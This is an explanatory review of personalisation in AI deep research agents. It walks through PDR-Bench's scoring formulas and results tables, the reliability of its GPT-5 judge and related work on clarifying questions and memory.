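# Personalisation in deep research agents: do the reports serve the user they were written for?

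## What it means for a research report to fit its reader

A deep research agent is an AI system that plans how to investigate a question, finds and reads many sources, and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer one, and several open-source versions exist. A run can take half an hour. Most of these agents did not originally tailor their reports to individual readers.

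Personalisation, or tailoring, means changing what the agent searches for, selects, explains or recommends because of who the user is. Somebody choosing a car or an investment has a budget, some prior knowledge and a few things they care about, and a report that ignores all of this leaves them most of the work. It is harder to say what counts as success, because a report can be exactly right for the user without mentioning them, and repeating their job title in every paragraph does not make it useful.

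### How the agent works, and where the user comes in

*Personalized Deep Research* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep research agent's work into planning, searching and writing. Reading happens during the search, but it should be considered separately because the agent makes choices while reading that the user never sees.

The agent first breaks the question into sub-questions and puts them in order. It then writes search queries, reads the results, and writes new queries for whatever is still missing. As it reads, it discards irrelevant passages and decides whether it has enough evidence to stop. Finally, it picks the passages worth using, arranges them and writes the report. Real runs don't always follow these steps. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* that an agent may go back to searching after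 it has started writing, and may finish without producing a visible draft.

Information about the user can enter at any of these points. Li and colleagues built an agent that uses it from planning through to writing. The agent plans its sub-questions from both the user's profile and the question. It searches the user's private files as well as public sources, so a work plan can draw on the user's earlier reports, for example. While it reads, one component filters passages and another determines whether to keep searching. The depth of the search should depend on the user, since experts don't need the standard background and a report pitched at them would be too dense for a novice. When the agent writes, it adjusts the order of sections, the level of detail and the tone.

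The early steps matter because an agent that sees the profile only when it writes can change vocabulary and emphasis, but can't cite a source it never looked for. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MyScholarQA, an agent from the Allen Institute for AI that answers researchers' questions from scientific papers. Before it starts, MyScholarQA proposes a list of actions, such as finding papers on a particular topic or adding a section on metrics. The user edits the list, and the agent uses it to generate search terms and write the report.

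Another way to personalise a report is to change the request and leave the agent as it is. Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*, train a separate model that rewrites the user's question before the agent sees it. At each step this model can look something up in stored memories of the user, ask the user a question, or stop and write the refined request. This is practical because people outside OpenAI can change what they type into its agent but not how the agent plans its searches.

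### What the agent has to go on

Researchers give agents quite different kinds of information about users, and the differences affect how hard the job is.

A persona is an explicit, structured description of a user. *Towards Personalized Deep Research* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the standard example. It introduces the Personalized Deep Research Bench, or PDR-Bench, a test that pairs 50 research tasks with user profiles from 25 volunteers. The volunteers described themselves on a long form that covers occupation, family and pets, daily routine, decision-making style, diet, exercise, medical history, income, debts and appetite for financial risk. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone gives an assistant a document like this.

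An assistant is more likely to have interaction context, meaning unstructured records such as notes and past chats, from which it must work out what the user needs. PDR-Bench also includes this kind of context, which six annotators created by playing the parts of the volunteers, recording notes and talking to an assistant in a phone app. Their instructions required every item to clearly indicate some trait of the persona, so that a reader could infer the persona from the records. They could add some noise as long as it didn't contradict the persona. This context is probably easier to interpret than the records on a real phone, many of which reveal nothing about the owner or were saved for somebody else.

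An inferred profile is a description of the user that a model writes from their documents or history. In MyScholarQA, the researcher picks some papers and a language model writes sentences about what the researcher knows, how they do research, how they write, who their work is for and what positions they hold. Each sentence cites the papers behind it, and the user can edit it or switch it off. This control seems important because a mistaken inference can steer every later report. Unlike volunteers who fill in a form, the user may not know the mistake is there.

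To assess whether the finished report suits the user, evaluators usually use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. PDR-Bench gives its judge the persona along with the report.

### Two runners and one request

In a case study by Liang and colleagues, a user asks for a training plan to run a first full marathon in three months and finish without injury. The user can train for an hour about five times a week, has no running experience and owns only basic running shoes. Two people from the benchmark's pool of users share this request.

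| | Supply chain manager | Psychology student |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Frequent business travel; married with a daughter; owns an Alaskan Malamute | Graduate student in clinical psychology; scholarship and part-time work; early riser |
| Health and exercise | Little exercise, mild obesity, neck discomfort | Yoga and light jogging |
| Main recommendations | Gradual weight loss, with guidance on running posture to protect the neck; hotel-gym training on trips; weekend runs with family and dog | Cheap equipment with free resources and apps; university or community running clubs; running as mindfulness practice; morning runs |

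Liang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of fit, and the two runners help to tell them apart.

*Goal alignment* is how well the report addresses what the user wants, including what they haven't stated. Both runners want to finish the race uninjured. For the manager, the agent has added the goal of losing weight, which isn't in the request.

*Content alignment* concerns whether the topics, depth and breadth suit the user's knowledge and interests. A clinical psychology student can connect a section on running as mindfulness with her training, but the manager might well skip it.

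*Presentation fit* covers language, structure and style. The case study shows only short lists of recommendations, so it doesn't illustrate this well, but the same advice on breathing could be written in clinical terms for her and in plain terms for him.

*Actionability and practicality* is how useful the report is for deciding or doing something. A manager who spends half the week in hotels can follow a hotel-gym session but not a plan built around a Tuesday night running club at home.

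These categories overlap. Hotel workouts, for example, are a matter of both content and practicality, and where a judge gives the credit is somewhat arbitrary. The categories are still useful because reports often enough do well in one and badly in another. A clear report pitched at exactly the student's level but built around a private coach would do well on content and presentation but badly on practicality, because she couldn't afford the coach.

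The deadline in the example is a deeper problem. Nuffield Health's *Marathon* programme runs for six months. A runner with three months to go is already well into it, and by the end of that month should be able to run 20 kilometres at a steady pace without stopping. In *Structured Training*, the coach Henry sells a 12-week plan for first-time marathon runners, but warns that it does not suit new runners or anyone who hasn't run consistently for the previous three months. These are training plans, one of them commercial, rather than medical studies. But they suggest that "in three months" and "without injury" conflict for a beginner, especially one who is overweight and rarely exercises. The best advice for the manager may be to pick a later race. A report that led with that advice could serve him very well without mentioning his dog.

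### Mentioning the user and serving them

A training plan that includes weekend runs with the manager's Malamute looks personal, and a judge that checks the report for traces of the persona will find one. The dog may even motivate the manager to go out. But replacing the Malamute with a cat should not change the weekly distances, the rest days or the choice of race. The manager's business travel may matter more, because the whole schedule could change without it.

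Liu and colleagues make this distinction precise. A task leaves some decisions open, each with several acceptable answers. They call a fact about the user *load-bearing* if changing it can alter which answers suit the user better for at least one of those decisions. By that standard, the travel is load-bearing for the training schedule, and the dog's breed almost certainly isn't. The definition depends only on the task and the user, so researchers can determine which facts ought to matter before they run any agent.

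Liu and colleagues are equally strict about what counts as a response. They count only the agent's own main advice, and exclude background, options it merely compares or rejects, and passages that restate what the user said. If a report opens with "as a busy manager with neck discomfort" but gives no advice that bears on either fact, they record no result for it. This seems right, because restating a persona is very easy for a language model.

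Yoon and Lee use a similar filter to choose which facts should go into a rewritten request. They keep a fact only if it can differ between users, would materially affect how the agent plans the research, and is not already in the question. The marathon request, for example, already includes "no running experience", so an agent that writes a beginner's plan is following instructions rather than personalising the report.

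These tests rule out a report that merely sounds as though somebody wrote it for the manager, but they don't guarantee good advice. An agent could take his weight into account, change the plan because of it, and still produce one that hurts his knees.

### Stated needs and inferred ones

Users often ask for much more, or much less, than they want. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "give me a report about deep research agents". Taken literally, the request covers memory, base models, applications in finance and health care, and much more, but the user might be a product manager who cares only about closed-source commercial products. Without further guidance, an agent follows its default reading of the request and might centre the report on ReAct, a technique for combining a model's reasoning with its actions, which would be of little use to this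 reader.

Luo and colleagues would rather have the agent ask questions before it starts than try to cover everything. They consider full coverage computationally intractable, and the product manager would still have to find the relevant pages. They reason that in an ordinary chat the user can correct a misunderstanding with one more message, whereas in deep research the user discovers it after a long wait.

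An agent that doesn't ask the user has to infer, and the marathon example shows how uncertain that is. The manager's persona lists mild obesity, but an agent would only be inferring that he wants to lose weight, and he may not want advice about his weight from a system he asked about running. In the request, the student has no running experience, but in her persona she jogs lightly. An agent has to decide which to believe, and if it trusts the persona, it may plan training that is too hard for her. This mismatch is possible because experts drafted the benchmark's tasks and the volunteers chose the ones relevant to them, but real users contradict their own records too.

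Yoon and Lee's model tracks whether it has enough evidence for each fact about the user to act on it. If it doesn't, it can search memory or ask the user. Training penalises asking more heavily because questions burden the user. Some questions only make sense after others. For example, the agent has no reason to ask the manager which hotels have treadmills until it knows that he travels.

### Writing for the user and writing like the user

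So far the user has been the reader. Some work also called personalisation treats the user as the author, and the two are easy to confuse.

Li and colleagues built a dataset that pairs every task with a document the user wrote. The agent receives a short summary or a few keywords, along with the user's earlier writing, and has to produce a scientific abstract, a Reddit post, a report or a speech script. For the Reddit posts, it should reproduce the user's sarcasm and irony. Li and colleagues compare the result with the original using measures of word overlap and an LLM judge. Text gets full marks for presentation if it needs no further editing.

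Imitating the user's writing is a sensible goal when the agent is ghostwriting, for example when an analyst wants a market report to send out under their own name. It is a poor guide to what the analyst needs to read. People often turn to a research agent because they don't know the subject, so they have no earlier document on it to imitate. The manager has presumably never written a marathon plan, and any plan he had written would be a poor model. Similarity to the user's own prose can therefore show whether an agent has learned their voice, but it is very weak evidence that the agent has understood what they need.

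High scores for imitating a reader's style and for being useful to that reader are evidence of different abilities, though the two are not entirely separate. MyScholarQA's profiles include how a researcher writes, and familiar terms help people understand what they read.

### From adaptive hypermedia to PDR-Bench

Personalisation is older than language models. Balepur and colleagues take their basic idea from Brusilovsky's 1996 work on adaptive hypermedia, which is to build a lasting model of the user and use it to adapt what the user gets. They also cite decades of research on search engines, including Teevan and colleagues (2005) and Dou and colleagues (2007), as a reason to expect that personalisation would help in AI search tools.

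Benchmarks for language models came much later, and at first they dealt with short tasks. LaMP, which Salemi and colleagues published in 2024, has seven classification and generation tasks that draw on a user's history. Several more benchmarks followed in 2025. PersonaFeedback separates tailoring a response to a known persona from inferring the persona, and PersonaLens tests personalisation in dialogue. PersonaGym, despite its similar name, measures how well a model stays in character when it plays a persona.

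Deep research had its own benchmarks by then. DeepResearch Bench has 100 PhD-level tasks across 22 fields, but its criteria don't depend on who will read the report. Liang and colleagues combined the two lines of work in PDR-Bench, posted in September 2025, which they describe as the first benchmark for personalisation in deep research agents. Li and colleagues make the same claim for their dataset, presented at a conference in July 2026. PDR-Bench came earlier, and only PDR-Bench treats the user as a reader.

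## Scoring reports against a user's persona

Liang and colleagues presented PDR-Bench at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, and other research groups have since scored their own methods on it. Its LLM judge is cheap enough to run on hundreds of reports, but any ranking of agents based on its scores depends on one model's assessment of how well each report fits the user.

### Tasks, volunteers and pairs

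The 50 tasks are split evenly across ten areas of daily life, including education, careers, health care and financial planning. People who work in these areas, such as travel bloggers, financial advisers and educational consultants, drafted the tasks. A committee of graduate researchers, data scientists and product managers then checked that each one required several steps of research, had a clear objective and suited personalisation. Because the committee looked for tasks that suited personalisation, the results probably don't apply to questions such as how a tax treaty works, where most readers need nearly the same report.

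The 25 volunteers vary in age, profession, income and stage of life, and their personas contain their own details rather than details generated by a model. The interaction context is less authentic. The six annotators acted out the volunteers' lives and produced 5,939 items in 85 person-days, for about $6,000. They had to collect at least five items for every preference in the persona, and between a fifth and a half of the items had to be conversations. Real people don't document their tastes so evenly. However, the benchmark's main results don't depend on these records, because the agents received the persona itself in those runs.

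Each volunteer read all 50 tasks and picked the ones relevant to their own life, and the committee narrowed the choices to five users per task, giving 250 task-user pairs. This is much better than random pairing, which could match someone who has no savings with a task about rebalancing a portfolio. Running and scoring every pair was too expensive, so Liang and colleagues kept three users per task and tested the agents on those 150 pairs. They collected the personas and context in Chinese and made a parallel English version, and they acknowledge that the content remains culturally Chinese in both.

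### How the P-score works

The P-score is PDR-Bench's 0 to 10 score for how well a report fits the persona. It combines the four kinds of fit from the marathon example: goal alignment, content alignment, presentation fit, and actionability and practicality.

A language model first reads the task and the persona and gives each of the four kinds of fit a weight for how much it matters in this case. The four weights add up to 1. The model then writes specific criteria for each kind of fit, again with weights that add up to 1. For the manager who wants to run a marathon, a criterion under actionability might be whether he can do the sessions in a hotel. A separate model, the judge, reads the report alongside the task, the persona and the criteria. For each criterion, it writes a short analysis and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10.

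The score for one kind of fit, S(d), is the weighted average of its criteria, and the P-score is the weighted average of the four kinds of fit:

S(d) = Σ w(c) × s(c)

P = Σ w(d) × S(d)

Here s(c) is the judge's score for criterion c, w(c) is the weight of that criterion, and w(d) is the weight of the kind of fit.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the weights 0.16, 0.39, 0.33 and 0.12. Suppose that these apply to the manager in the order goal, content, presentation and actionability, and that an agent has written him a plan that is pleasant to read but hard to follow on the road. The scores here are invented. Under content, say, there are three criteria: whether the plan explains running terms to a beginner (weight 0.5, score 8), whether it covers running with excess weight and a sore neck (weight 0.3, score 6), and whether it has anything on running with a large dog (weight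 0.2, score 5). The content score is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.8. If the plan gets 5 for goals, 8 for presentation and 4 for actionability, the result is

P = 0.16 × 5 + 0.39 × 6.8 + 0.33 × 8 + 0.12 × 4 = 6.57

The judge's instructions describe 6 to 8 as good, so a plan that the manager can't follow would count as good. If the weights were instead 0.3 for goals, 0.2 for content, 0.1 for presentation and 0.4 for actionability, the same plan with the same four scores would get 5.26, which is only average. Changing the weights lowers the result by 1.3 points, more than the gap between OpenAI's o3 Deep Research and the lowest-scoring system in the benchmark.

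The benchmark's usual weights seem closer to the ones that favour actionability. Liang and colleagues publish each system's average for each kind of fit, and weighting those averages by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 reproduces the P-scores of all ten systems to within 0.08. The weights from the illustration, in the same order, would give Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research a P-score of 5.57 instead of its actual 5.12. So presentation probably makes up only about a tenth of a typical P-score.

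### Where the criteria come from

The criteria are a bigger worry than the weights. Liang and colleagues instruct the model that writes them to give higher weight, under content alignment, to "criteria directly tied to unique personal traits". But a unique trait, such as owning an Alaskan Malamute, may matter little to the task. A model that follows the instruction closely could give the dog too much weight, and an agent that works the dog into the plan would then score higher. Liang and colleagues also instruct the model to write criteria that suit the task, which should limit the problem.

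The volunteers also didn't help write the criteria. They described themselves and picked tasks, and a language model then guessed what each of them would want from a report. The agents have to make the same guess. If the agent and the criteria-writing model both assume that a mildly obese man who asks about running wants to lose weight, the report scores well whether or not he does. Their agreement therefore isn't very strong evidence of what he wants. This sort of gap led Balepur and colleagues to interview 21 researchers, looking for errors that automatic scores miss.

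Yoon and Lee are similarly cautious in building training data from the benchmark's criteria. They use its weights only as a supporting signal, because the weights come from the benchmark's own evaluator, and decide separately which facts about the user are essential.

### Quality and reliability

PDR-Bench also scores each report for quality and reliability. The quality score, or Q-score, covers depth and insight, logical coherence, and clarity and readability. It uses the same weights, criteria and 0 to 10 ratings, but the models are given only the task and the report, not the persona, so a report can get full marks for quality even if it doesn't suit the user.

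Reliability is closer to counting. A model extracts every verifiable factual statement from the report, along with any source the report cites for it, and removes duplicates. A program fetches each cited page, and the model decides whether the page supports the claim. Two numbers come out of this:

Factual accuracy (FA) = 10 × cited claims that the cited page supports ÷ all cited claims

Citation coverage (CC) = 10 × cited claims ÷ all factual claims

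The reliability score, R, is the average of FA and CC. If a report makes 50 factual claims and cites sources for 40 of them, and those sources support 30 of the 40, then FA is 7.5, CC is 8 and R is 7.75.

"Factual accuracy" (FA) is a slightly misleading name, because it measures whether the cited sources support the report's claims. A true claim with the wrong link lowers FA, as does a claim whose support the model can't determine. A false claim with no citation doesn't affect FA, but it lowers CC.

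The model also ignores opinions, predictions, plans and recommendations. This makes sense for a fact check, but it excludes most of a training plan, which consists mainly of recommendations. If the plan recommends that an overweight beginner double his weekly distance, neither FA nor CC captures the problem. The judge that gives the P-score might detect it, but can draw only on its own knowledge of running.

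The overall score is the plain average of the three:

Overall = (P + Q + R) ÷ 3

Liang and colleagues allow for other weights in this formula, but by default they give all three the same.

### The main results

Liang and colleagues tested ten systems from 2025, giving each one both the task and the full persona. Three are commercial deep research products, three are open-source agents (OAgents, ByteDance's DeerFlow and MiroMind's MiroFlow), and four are language models with a search tool, which look things up but don't carry out a long investigation.

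The quality column below follows from the others, since the overall score is an average of three numbers and the rest are published.

| System | P-score | Quality | FA | CC | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAgents | 6.78 | 7.1 | 3.77 | 8.32 | 6.64 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research | 5.12 | 5.8 | 8.40 | 9.26 | 6.58 |
| o3 Deep Research | 5.46 | 5.9 | 6.84 | 7.14 | 6.11 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 4.58 | 5.0 | 7.68 | 9.02 | 5.99 |
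| MiroFlow | 6.65 | 6.8 | 7.29 | 0.44 | 5.78 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro with search | 4.70 | 5.1 | 6.99 | 6.62 | 5.53 |
| DeerFlow | 5.38 | 5.9 | 6.85 | 2.32 | 5.30 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 4.27 | 4.7 | 8.44 | 3.67 | 5.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 4.37 | 4.8 | 8.27 | 2.37 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 4.52 | 4.9 | 6.75 | 0.10 | 4.28 |

The paper's commentary on these results confuses overall scores with personalisation scores. It reports that OAgents has the strongest personalisation, with a score of 6.64, but that is its overall score, which includes quality and reliability. Its P-score is 6.78. The commentary makes the same mistake with Gemini's 6.58, which it describes as the best score among commercial systems that are only slightly behind on personalisation.

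The slip matters because OAgents beats Gemini by only 0.06 overall but by 1.66 on personalisation. o3 Deep Research, another commercial product, and the open-source DeerFlow also fit the persona better than Gemini. However, DeerFlow comes last of the six deep research agents overall, largely because it leaves most of its factual claims uncited.

Multiplying FA by CC gives a rough estimate of the share of factual claims that carry a supporting citation. The estimate is about 78% for Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, 31% for OAgents and 3% for MiroFlow. MiroFlow's few citations are mostly sound, but readers have almost nothing to check its report against.

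### How good writing makes up for bad citations

OAgents came first overall even though the cited pages supported only 38% of its cited claims, because FA has little weight in the overall score. R counts for a third of that score and FA is half of R, so a point of FA adds a sixth of a point overall, while a point of P or Q adds a third. Compared with Gemini, OAgents loses about 0.93 points on reliability and gains about 0.99 on personalisation and quality.

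If none of OAgents' citations had held up, its overall score would have been 6.01, still higher than that of Perplexity Deep Research, whose cited pages supported 77% of its cited claims. Raising the weight on reliability by less than a tenth would have put Gemini first, so the ranking can't really settle which agent is better.

Averaging FA with CC causes a similar problem. An agent that made 100 factual claims, cited a source for only one and got that claim right would have an FA of 10, a CC of 0.1 and a reliability score (R) of 5.05, which is better than MiroFlow's or DeerFlow's.

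OAgents leads Gemini by 1.30 points on presentation and 0.69 on clarity, but by 1.67 on depth and 2.36 on actionability, which sound like measures of substance. Strictly speaking, then, not much of its advantage is style. However, the judge rates depth and actionability without opening the report's sources. A plan that cites a study for the exact weekly distance a heavy beginner can safely run will seem deeper and more usable than one that admits the evidence is thin, even if the study contains no such figure.

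Some of OAgents' claims may be true but have the wrong link, so its low FA doesn't prove that they are false. The page-fetching tool is probably not at fault, because DeerFlow and MiroFlow used the same web search and reading tools, and their citations held up about as well as o3's. Comparing different agents also can't show whether an agent has to give up accuracy to fit the user.

### Does the judge agree with people?

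GPT-5 gave the P- and Q-scores, and the cheaper GPT-5-Mini checked the citations. To see whether GPT-5's ratings match human ones, Liang and colleagues had a panel of people score the reports by MiroFlow and o3 Deep Research for 15 queries, using the same criteria.

GPT-5 and the panel each compared the two reports criterion by criterion, judging either MiroFlow's or o3's better or calling a tie. GPT-5 reached the same result as the panel 43% of the time, which is better, but not much better, than the roughly 33% expected from picking one of the three results at random.

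The figure may slightly understate how well GPT-5 agrees with the panel. GPT-5 scores in whole numbers, so it probably often gives both reports the same score. If the panel's scores were averages of several people's, the panel would rarely tie, and nearly every tie by GPT-5 would count as a disagreement. If GPT-5 tied on 30% of the criteria and the panel never did, GPT-5 would have agreed with the panel on 61% of the criteria where it preferred one report, which is still weak for a choice between two. It would help to know how often two people on the panel agreed with each other, because sensible people can differ on how well a report fits a persona.

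The low agreement is more troubling given which reports were compared. GPT-5 rated MiroFlow above o3 on all four kinds of fit and all three aspects of quality over the 150 pairs, usually by about a point or more. It presumably preferred MiroFlow on most criteria in the 15 queries too. If so, the panel must often have preferred o3 or seen no difference. The human evidence for the paper's main conclusion, that open-source agents personalise better than commercial ones, therefore seems much weaker than the evidence from GPT-5's scores.

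GPT-5's ratings also differed from the panel's by 1.40 points on average. Such errors matter less when scores are averaged. If they were independent across reports, an average over 150 reports would be off by only about 0.1. The gap of 0.13 between the P-scores of OAgents and MiroFlow could easily be noise of this kind, but the gap of 1.66 between OAgents and Gemini couldn't. Adding more reports would not, however, remove errors caused by a consistent preference for one sort of report.

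Liang and colleagues tried two other judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the panel on 39% of the comparisons, and its ratings were off by 1.44 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched on 40%, and its ratings were off by 2.33 points. GPT-5 did best, at 43%, and at $0.68 per query it was cheaper than Claude. But with only 15 queries, the difference between 43% and 39% is little reason to trust one judge over another.

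Other automatic scores may agree more closely with human judges. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du et al., 2026) describes its evaluation of deep research reports as highly aligned with expert judges. Those experts assess a report's general quality, which is probably easier to agree on than whether the report suits somebody they have never met. In PDR-Bench, the panel also had to accept the criteria that the language model wrote, so the test can show that GPT-5 applies those criteria roughly as people do, but not that they are the right criteria.

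### The judge's relatives and the benchmark's authors

All three open-source agents ran on GPT-5-Mini, a smaller model from the same family as the judge, GPT-5. A language model may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own, in which case GPT-5 would tend to rate these reports higher than people do. The low agreement with the human panel is consistent with this, since one of the two agents in that test was MiroFlow, which is among the three.

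The results give some reasons to doubt that this fully explains the scores. DeerFlow ran on the same model as OAgents but scored 1.40 points lower for personalisation, so the agent's design matters. GPT-4.1 did badly even though it also comes from OpenAI. And when GPT-5-Mini checked citations, it didn't obviously favour its own reports, since OAgents got the lowest FA.

It's also possible that GPT-5-Mini was simply better at using a persona, since it was newer than the models behind the commercial products. Liang and colleagues didn't test it with a plain search tool, so their results can't separate the open-source agents' contribution from the model's. The nearest comparison is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 4.70 with a search tool and 5.12 as a full deep research product. If that gain is typical, the agent around the model improves the score, but by far too little to explain a 6.78.

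The benchmark's authors also have a stake in the winner, OAgents. Six of the 14 also wrote the OAgents paper, including He Zhu, its first author, and Wangchunshu Zhou, the last author on both papers. Zhou is a corresponding author of PDR-Bench and works at the phone maker OPPO. *Efficient Agents* (2025), a paper by OPPO's AI Agent Team, lists Zhou and Zhu as contacts and links to the OAgents repository for its code.

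Liang and colleagues may have given OAgents an advantage because it is their own software and they know how to get the best out of it. They set it to run for up to eight steps and left DeerFlow and MiroFlow on their default settings. With the persona, a query cost $1.70 on OAgents, $1.11 on MiroFlow and $0.57 on DeerFlow, and the systems' P-scores rank in the same order. Some of OAgents' lead over DeerFlow may come from doing more work, since each query cost three times as much. This is not evidence of foul play, and Liang and colleagues did publish the embarrassing figure for OAgents' citations.

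An independent group could settle much of this by rerunning the evaluation with an equal budget for each agent and judges from several companies, but nobody seems to have published such a rerun.

### Later runs

Two later papers use PDR-Bench for their own purposes, and both include runs without any special personalisation method. These papers are the best available check on how reliable the scores are.

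Yoon and Lee ran OAgents in August 2026 on GPT-5-Mini with a limit of eight steps, as in the original tests, but with the newer GPT-5.4 as judge. Given only the task, without the persona, OAgents got a P-score of 5.05, compared with 6.17 in the original tests. The new judge may be stricter, but Yoon and Lee also used 45 pairs instead of 150, the English version of the benchmark and a different search service, any of which could have contributed to the drop. They scored each report three times and averaged the results, which should reduce the randomness in the judge's ratings but not any bias.

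A drop of 1.12 points is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring systems in the original results, so P-scores from different papers are comparable only if the judge and the pairs are the same. Yoon and Lee compare different ways of rewriting the request for one agent, and avoid comparing scores between agents even within their own experiment.

In February 2026, Luo and colleagues tested more recent products on 50 pairs they selected. Google's Deep Research agent, by then powered by Gemini 3 Pro, scored 6.52 when it started work without asking the user anything, and 7.06 when a clarifying model they had trained questioned a simulated user first. The research agent from Tavily, a search company, scored slightly higher, with 6.62 and 7.21.

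This looks like real progress for Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro agent scored 4.57 in the original tests when it saw only the task. o3 Deep Research appears in both experiments, so it provides a rough check on whether the later judge or pairs were easier. It scored 5.13 without the persona in the original tests and 5.29 without clarifying questions in the later ones. If the scoring had become much more generous, o3 should have gained more than 0.16 points. So a commercial product given only the request now probably scores about as well as the best open-source agents did in 2025 when given the whole persona, which weakens the claim that commercial agents lag behind at personalisation.

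Neither paper reports reliability. Yoon and Lee leave it out because they think it mostly reflects how the underlying agent handles citations, which their method doesn't change. That is reasonable for their purposes, but readers can't tell from PDR-Bench whether the newer agents' citations are any better than OAgents'.

The newest system with a published P-score appears to be the Gemini 3 Pro agent, a preview version from December 2025, so the benchmark's scores are about a year behind the models people now use. Newer models have scores on general tests of deep research, but these measure the research itself and not its fit to a persona. *DRBench Pro* (November 2026) collects such scores, including a comparison of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and labels each by whether it came from a complete product, a model with its own search tools, or a model inside somebody else's research framework.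 PDR-Bench's comparison of OAgents with Gemini would benefit from the same labels, because it compares a framework running on one company's model with another company's finished product.

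## How much the persona, the user's history and memory systems add

An agent can get a high P-score without making good use of the persona, because a good training plan, for example, suits many runners. To measure the effect of giving agents information about the user, Liang and colleagues ran all ten systems in three conditions: the task alone, the task plus the user's interaction context, and the task plus the persona. The judge saw the persona in every condition, so in the task-only runs it rated how well a report fitted a user the agent knew only from the request.

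| System | Task only | With context | With persona | Gain from persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAgents | 6.17 | 6.53 | 6.78 | 0.61 |
| MiroFlow | 5.82 | 6.07 | 6.65 | 0.83 |
| o3 Deep Research | 5.13 | 5.48 | 5.46 | 0.33 |
| DeerFlow | 5.11 | 5.02 | 5.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research | 4.57 | 4.70 | 5.12 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.37 | 0.37 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro with search | 3.96 | 4.55 | 4.70 | 0.74 |
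| GPT-4.1 with search | 3.79 | 4.41 | 4.52 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 3.58 | 4.19 | 4.58 | 1.00 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.52 | 4.15 | 4.27 | 0.75 |

The persona raised all ten scores, by 0.62 points on average. Interaction context raised eight of them, and its average gain was 0.33 points. Context also cost more, presumably because the records are much longer than a persona. A query on OAgents cost $1.60 with the task alone, $1.70 with the persona and $3.00 with the context. For Sonar Reasoning Pro, the context raised the cost from 2 cents to 78 cents.

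### How well agents do without knowing the user

Agents given only the task scored between 3.52 and 6.17, a gap of 2.65 points, which is more than four times the average gain from adding the persona. OAgents scored higher without the persona than every other system except MiroFlow did with it. The top five agents rank in the same order with and without the persona.

Across the ten systems, the P-scores also have a 0.99 correlation with the quality scores, even though the judge rates quality without seeing the persona. Part of this may be a halo effect, since GPT-5 gave both scores, and better agents may also be better at everything. Either way, the P-score seems to rank agents mostly by how useful their reports would be to anyone who made the request.

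Some of that baseline is legitimate. The marathon request already reveals the runner's experience, free time and shoes, and a clear, safe plan for a beginner serves both the manager and the student. But the last column is a better guide than the P-score to which agent makes the most of a persona. Perplexity Deep Research gains the most, while OAgents, the overall winner, gains about the average amount. The gains are an imperfect guide too, because an agent that starts low has more room to improve.

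Other criteria can separate tailored reports from generic ones much more sharply. In a pilot by Liu and colleagues, a user wanted a six-month plan for communicating better with her child. Reports written without information about her scored 0.07 on a rubric for this user, while reports by agents that had seen a dialogue explaining her situation scored 0.86 to 0.95. The pilot covered only one task and one user, but it suggests that PDR-Bench's high baseline comes from its criteria and judge, and that a benchmark could avoid such a baseline.

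LLM judges may be part of the problem, because they seem to be bad at detecting missing personalisation. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five LLM evaluators on 403 scenarios in which a user's history should influence a response to some degree. The evaluators did worst when the response used the history too little. They often detected that something was wrong but mistook this for too much use of the history. People did substantially better.

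The gain from the persona could also be partly cosmetic. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) asked a model to write as if it knew the user well, without telling it anything about the user. When an LLM judge rated the responses against a persona, the average rating rose from 0.81 to 1.78, while the rating for general quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46. Both persona ratings are very low, and the judge rated chat responses as a whole. PDR-Bench's specific criteria are probably harder to satisfy with false familiarity. Still, false familiarity raised the persona rating by about one point in *APM*, and a full persona adds 0.62 in PDR-Bench.

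In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators compared generic chat responses with ones that five language models had tailored to facts about the user. They saw only a marginal benefit from tailoring, and it made some open-source models' responses worse. The models didn't have to work out which facts were relevant, because the same annotators had already voted on that. The annotators weren't the users themselves, who might have cared more about the tailoring.

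### Where more information didn't help

Liang and colleagues' claim that more information "consistently" improves personalisation in three of the systems, and on every part of the score, is mostly but not entirely right. o3 Deep Research, one of the three, scored slightly lower with the persona than with the context, and its presentation score fell from 5.62 with the task alone to 5.57 with the persona.

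The full results include more exceptions, with context lowering DeerFlow's score by 0.09 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 0.15. Random error in the judge's ratings could account for DeerFlow's drop and perhaps for Claude's. But Claude's scores on individual measures changed more than its average. With context, its content score rose from 3.63 to 4.06, while presentation fell from 5.32 to 4.80 and actionability from 3.99 to 3.54. The context made Claude's queries about ten times as expensive, so the prompts were probably very long, which may have made it harder for the model to produce a usable report.

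Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research shows the same trade-off with the persona. Its content score rose by 1.88 points, the largest improvement of any system, but presentation fell from 6.49 to 5.83 and actionability from 4.77 to 4.56. All three commercial deep research products scored lower on presentation with the persona, while the other seven systems scored higher. The persona appears to have helped Gemini choose what to cover but also to have made the result harder to use.

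Averaged over the ten systems, the persona added 1.15 points for content, 0.83 for goals, 0.38 for actionability and only 0.07 for presentation. This is mildly encouraging, because knowing the user should affect what a report covers more than how it reads. The content gain could still be cosmetic, though, because a paragraph about an irrelevant personal detail, such as the manager's dog, would probably count as content.

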